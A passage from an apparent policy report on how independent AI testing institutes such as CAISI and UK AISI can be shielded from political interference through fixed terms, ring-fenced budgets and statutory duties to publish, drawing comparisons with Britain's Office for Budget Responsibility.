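| Regulator | Often a fixed term, with removal only for stated reasons | Usually for final decisions, less often for the technical work behind them |
| Ministry | None beyond ordinary employment rights | Rarely |
| Technical agency under a ministry | Depends on its statute, and often none | Often a custom rather than a duty |
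| Central unit | None, since its head depends on the leader's confidence | Rarely, and leaders may claim confidentiality |
| Advisory body | Varies from a fixed term to none | Varies, but some statutes require it |

The EU AI Office is an exception among regulators because it is a directorate of the Commission, so its head lacks the fixed term that protects the head of an independent agency. Its permanent officials are hard to dismiss, but many of its specialists are on contracts that expire.

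The Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes Britain's official economic forecasts, shows how well the law can protect a body without powers. Its chair serves a five-year term, and the finance minister can't dismiss the chair without the consent of a parliamentary committee. A 2011 law also requires it to publish its forecasts and lets it choose its methods. David Nutt, who chaired the government's drugs advisory council, had no such legal protection when the Home Secretary dismissed him in 2009. The following year, the government issued principles that recognise advisers' freedom to speak, but they aren't legally binding.

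Even a statute offers less protection if the courts don't enforce it quickly. American law lets the President remove members of the National Transportation Safety Board only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025, President Trump removed one member, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. Trump has also revived a job category for career officials who influence policy, and officials in it lose most of their rights to appeal against dismissal. A tester whose findings often changed decisions could plausibly be placed in that category, so specialists could lose job security by becoming influential.

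Budgets are another means of control. According to the Institute for Progress, NIST's leaders can redirect about 70% of a research account worth $1.1 billion. They could give CAISI the full $84 million from this account without asking Congress for more, but a later director could take the money back just as easily. A director would find it harder to divert money that Congress sets aside for CAISI by name, or to drop a duty that Congress writes into law. Transformer's account of the bills before Congress suggests that this stability could also help CAISI recruit, since people are more willing to leave a good job for an institute that will still exist in two years.

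Control of publication is the hardest to see from outside. In May 2026, a month before CAISI's reports on models stopped, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about the centre's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer. UK AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, Mint reports. Companies would be unlikely to share their models without such protection for their secrets, but the agreements also make it risky for staff to reveal that a minister has suppressed a finding. British law overrides the agreements when a worker reports serious wrongdoing through the proper channels, unless the disclosure is itself a crime, as it may be for classified material.

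Parliament could give UK AISI a duty to publish like that of the Office for Budget Responsibility, wherever the institute sits in government. The duty would need an exception for details that could help attackers. If a minister alone decided what the exception covered, they could withhold so much that the duty would have little effect. A small group of MPs with security clearance could check the minister's decisions, much as Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the spy agencies.
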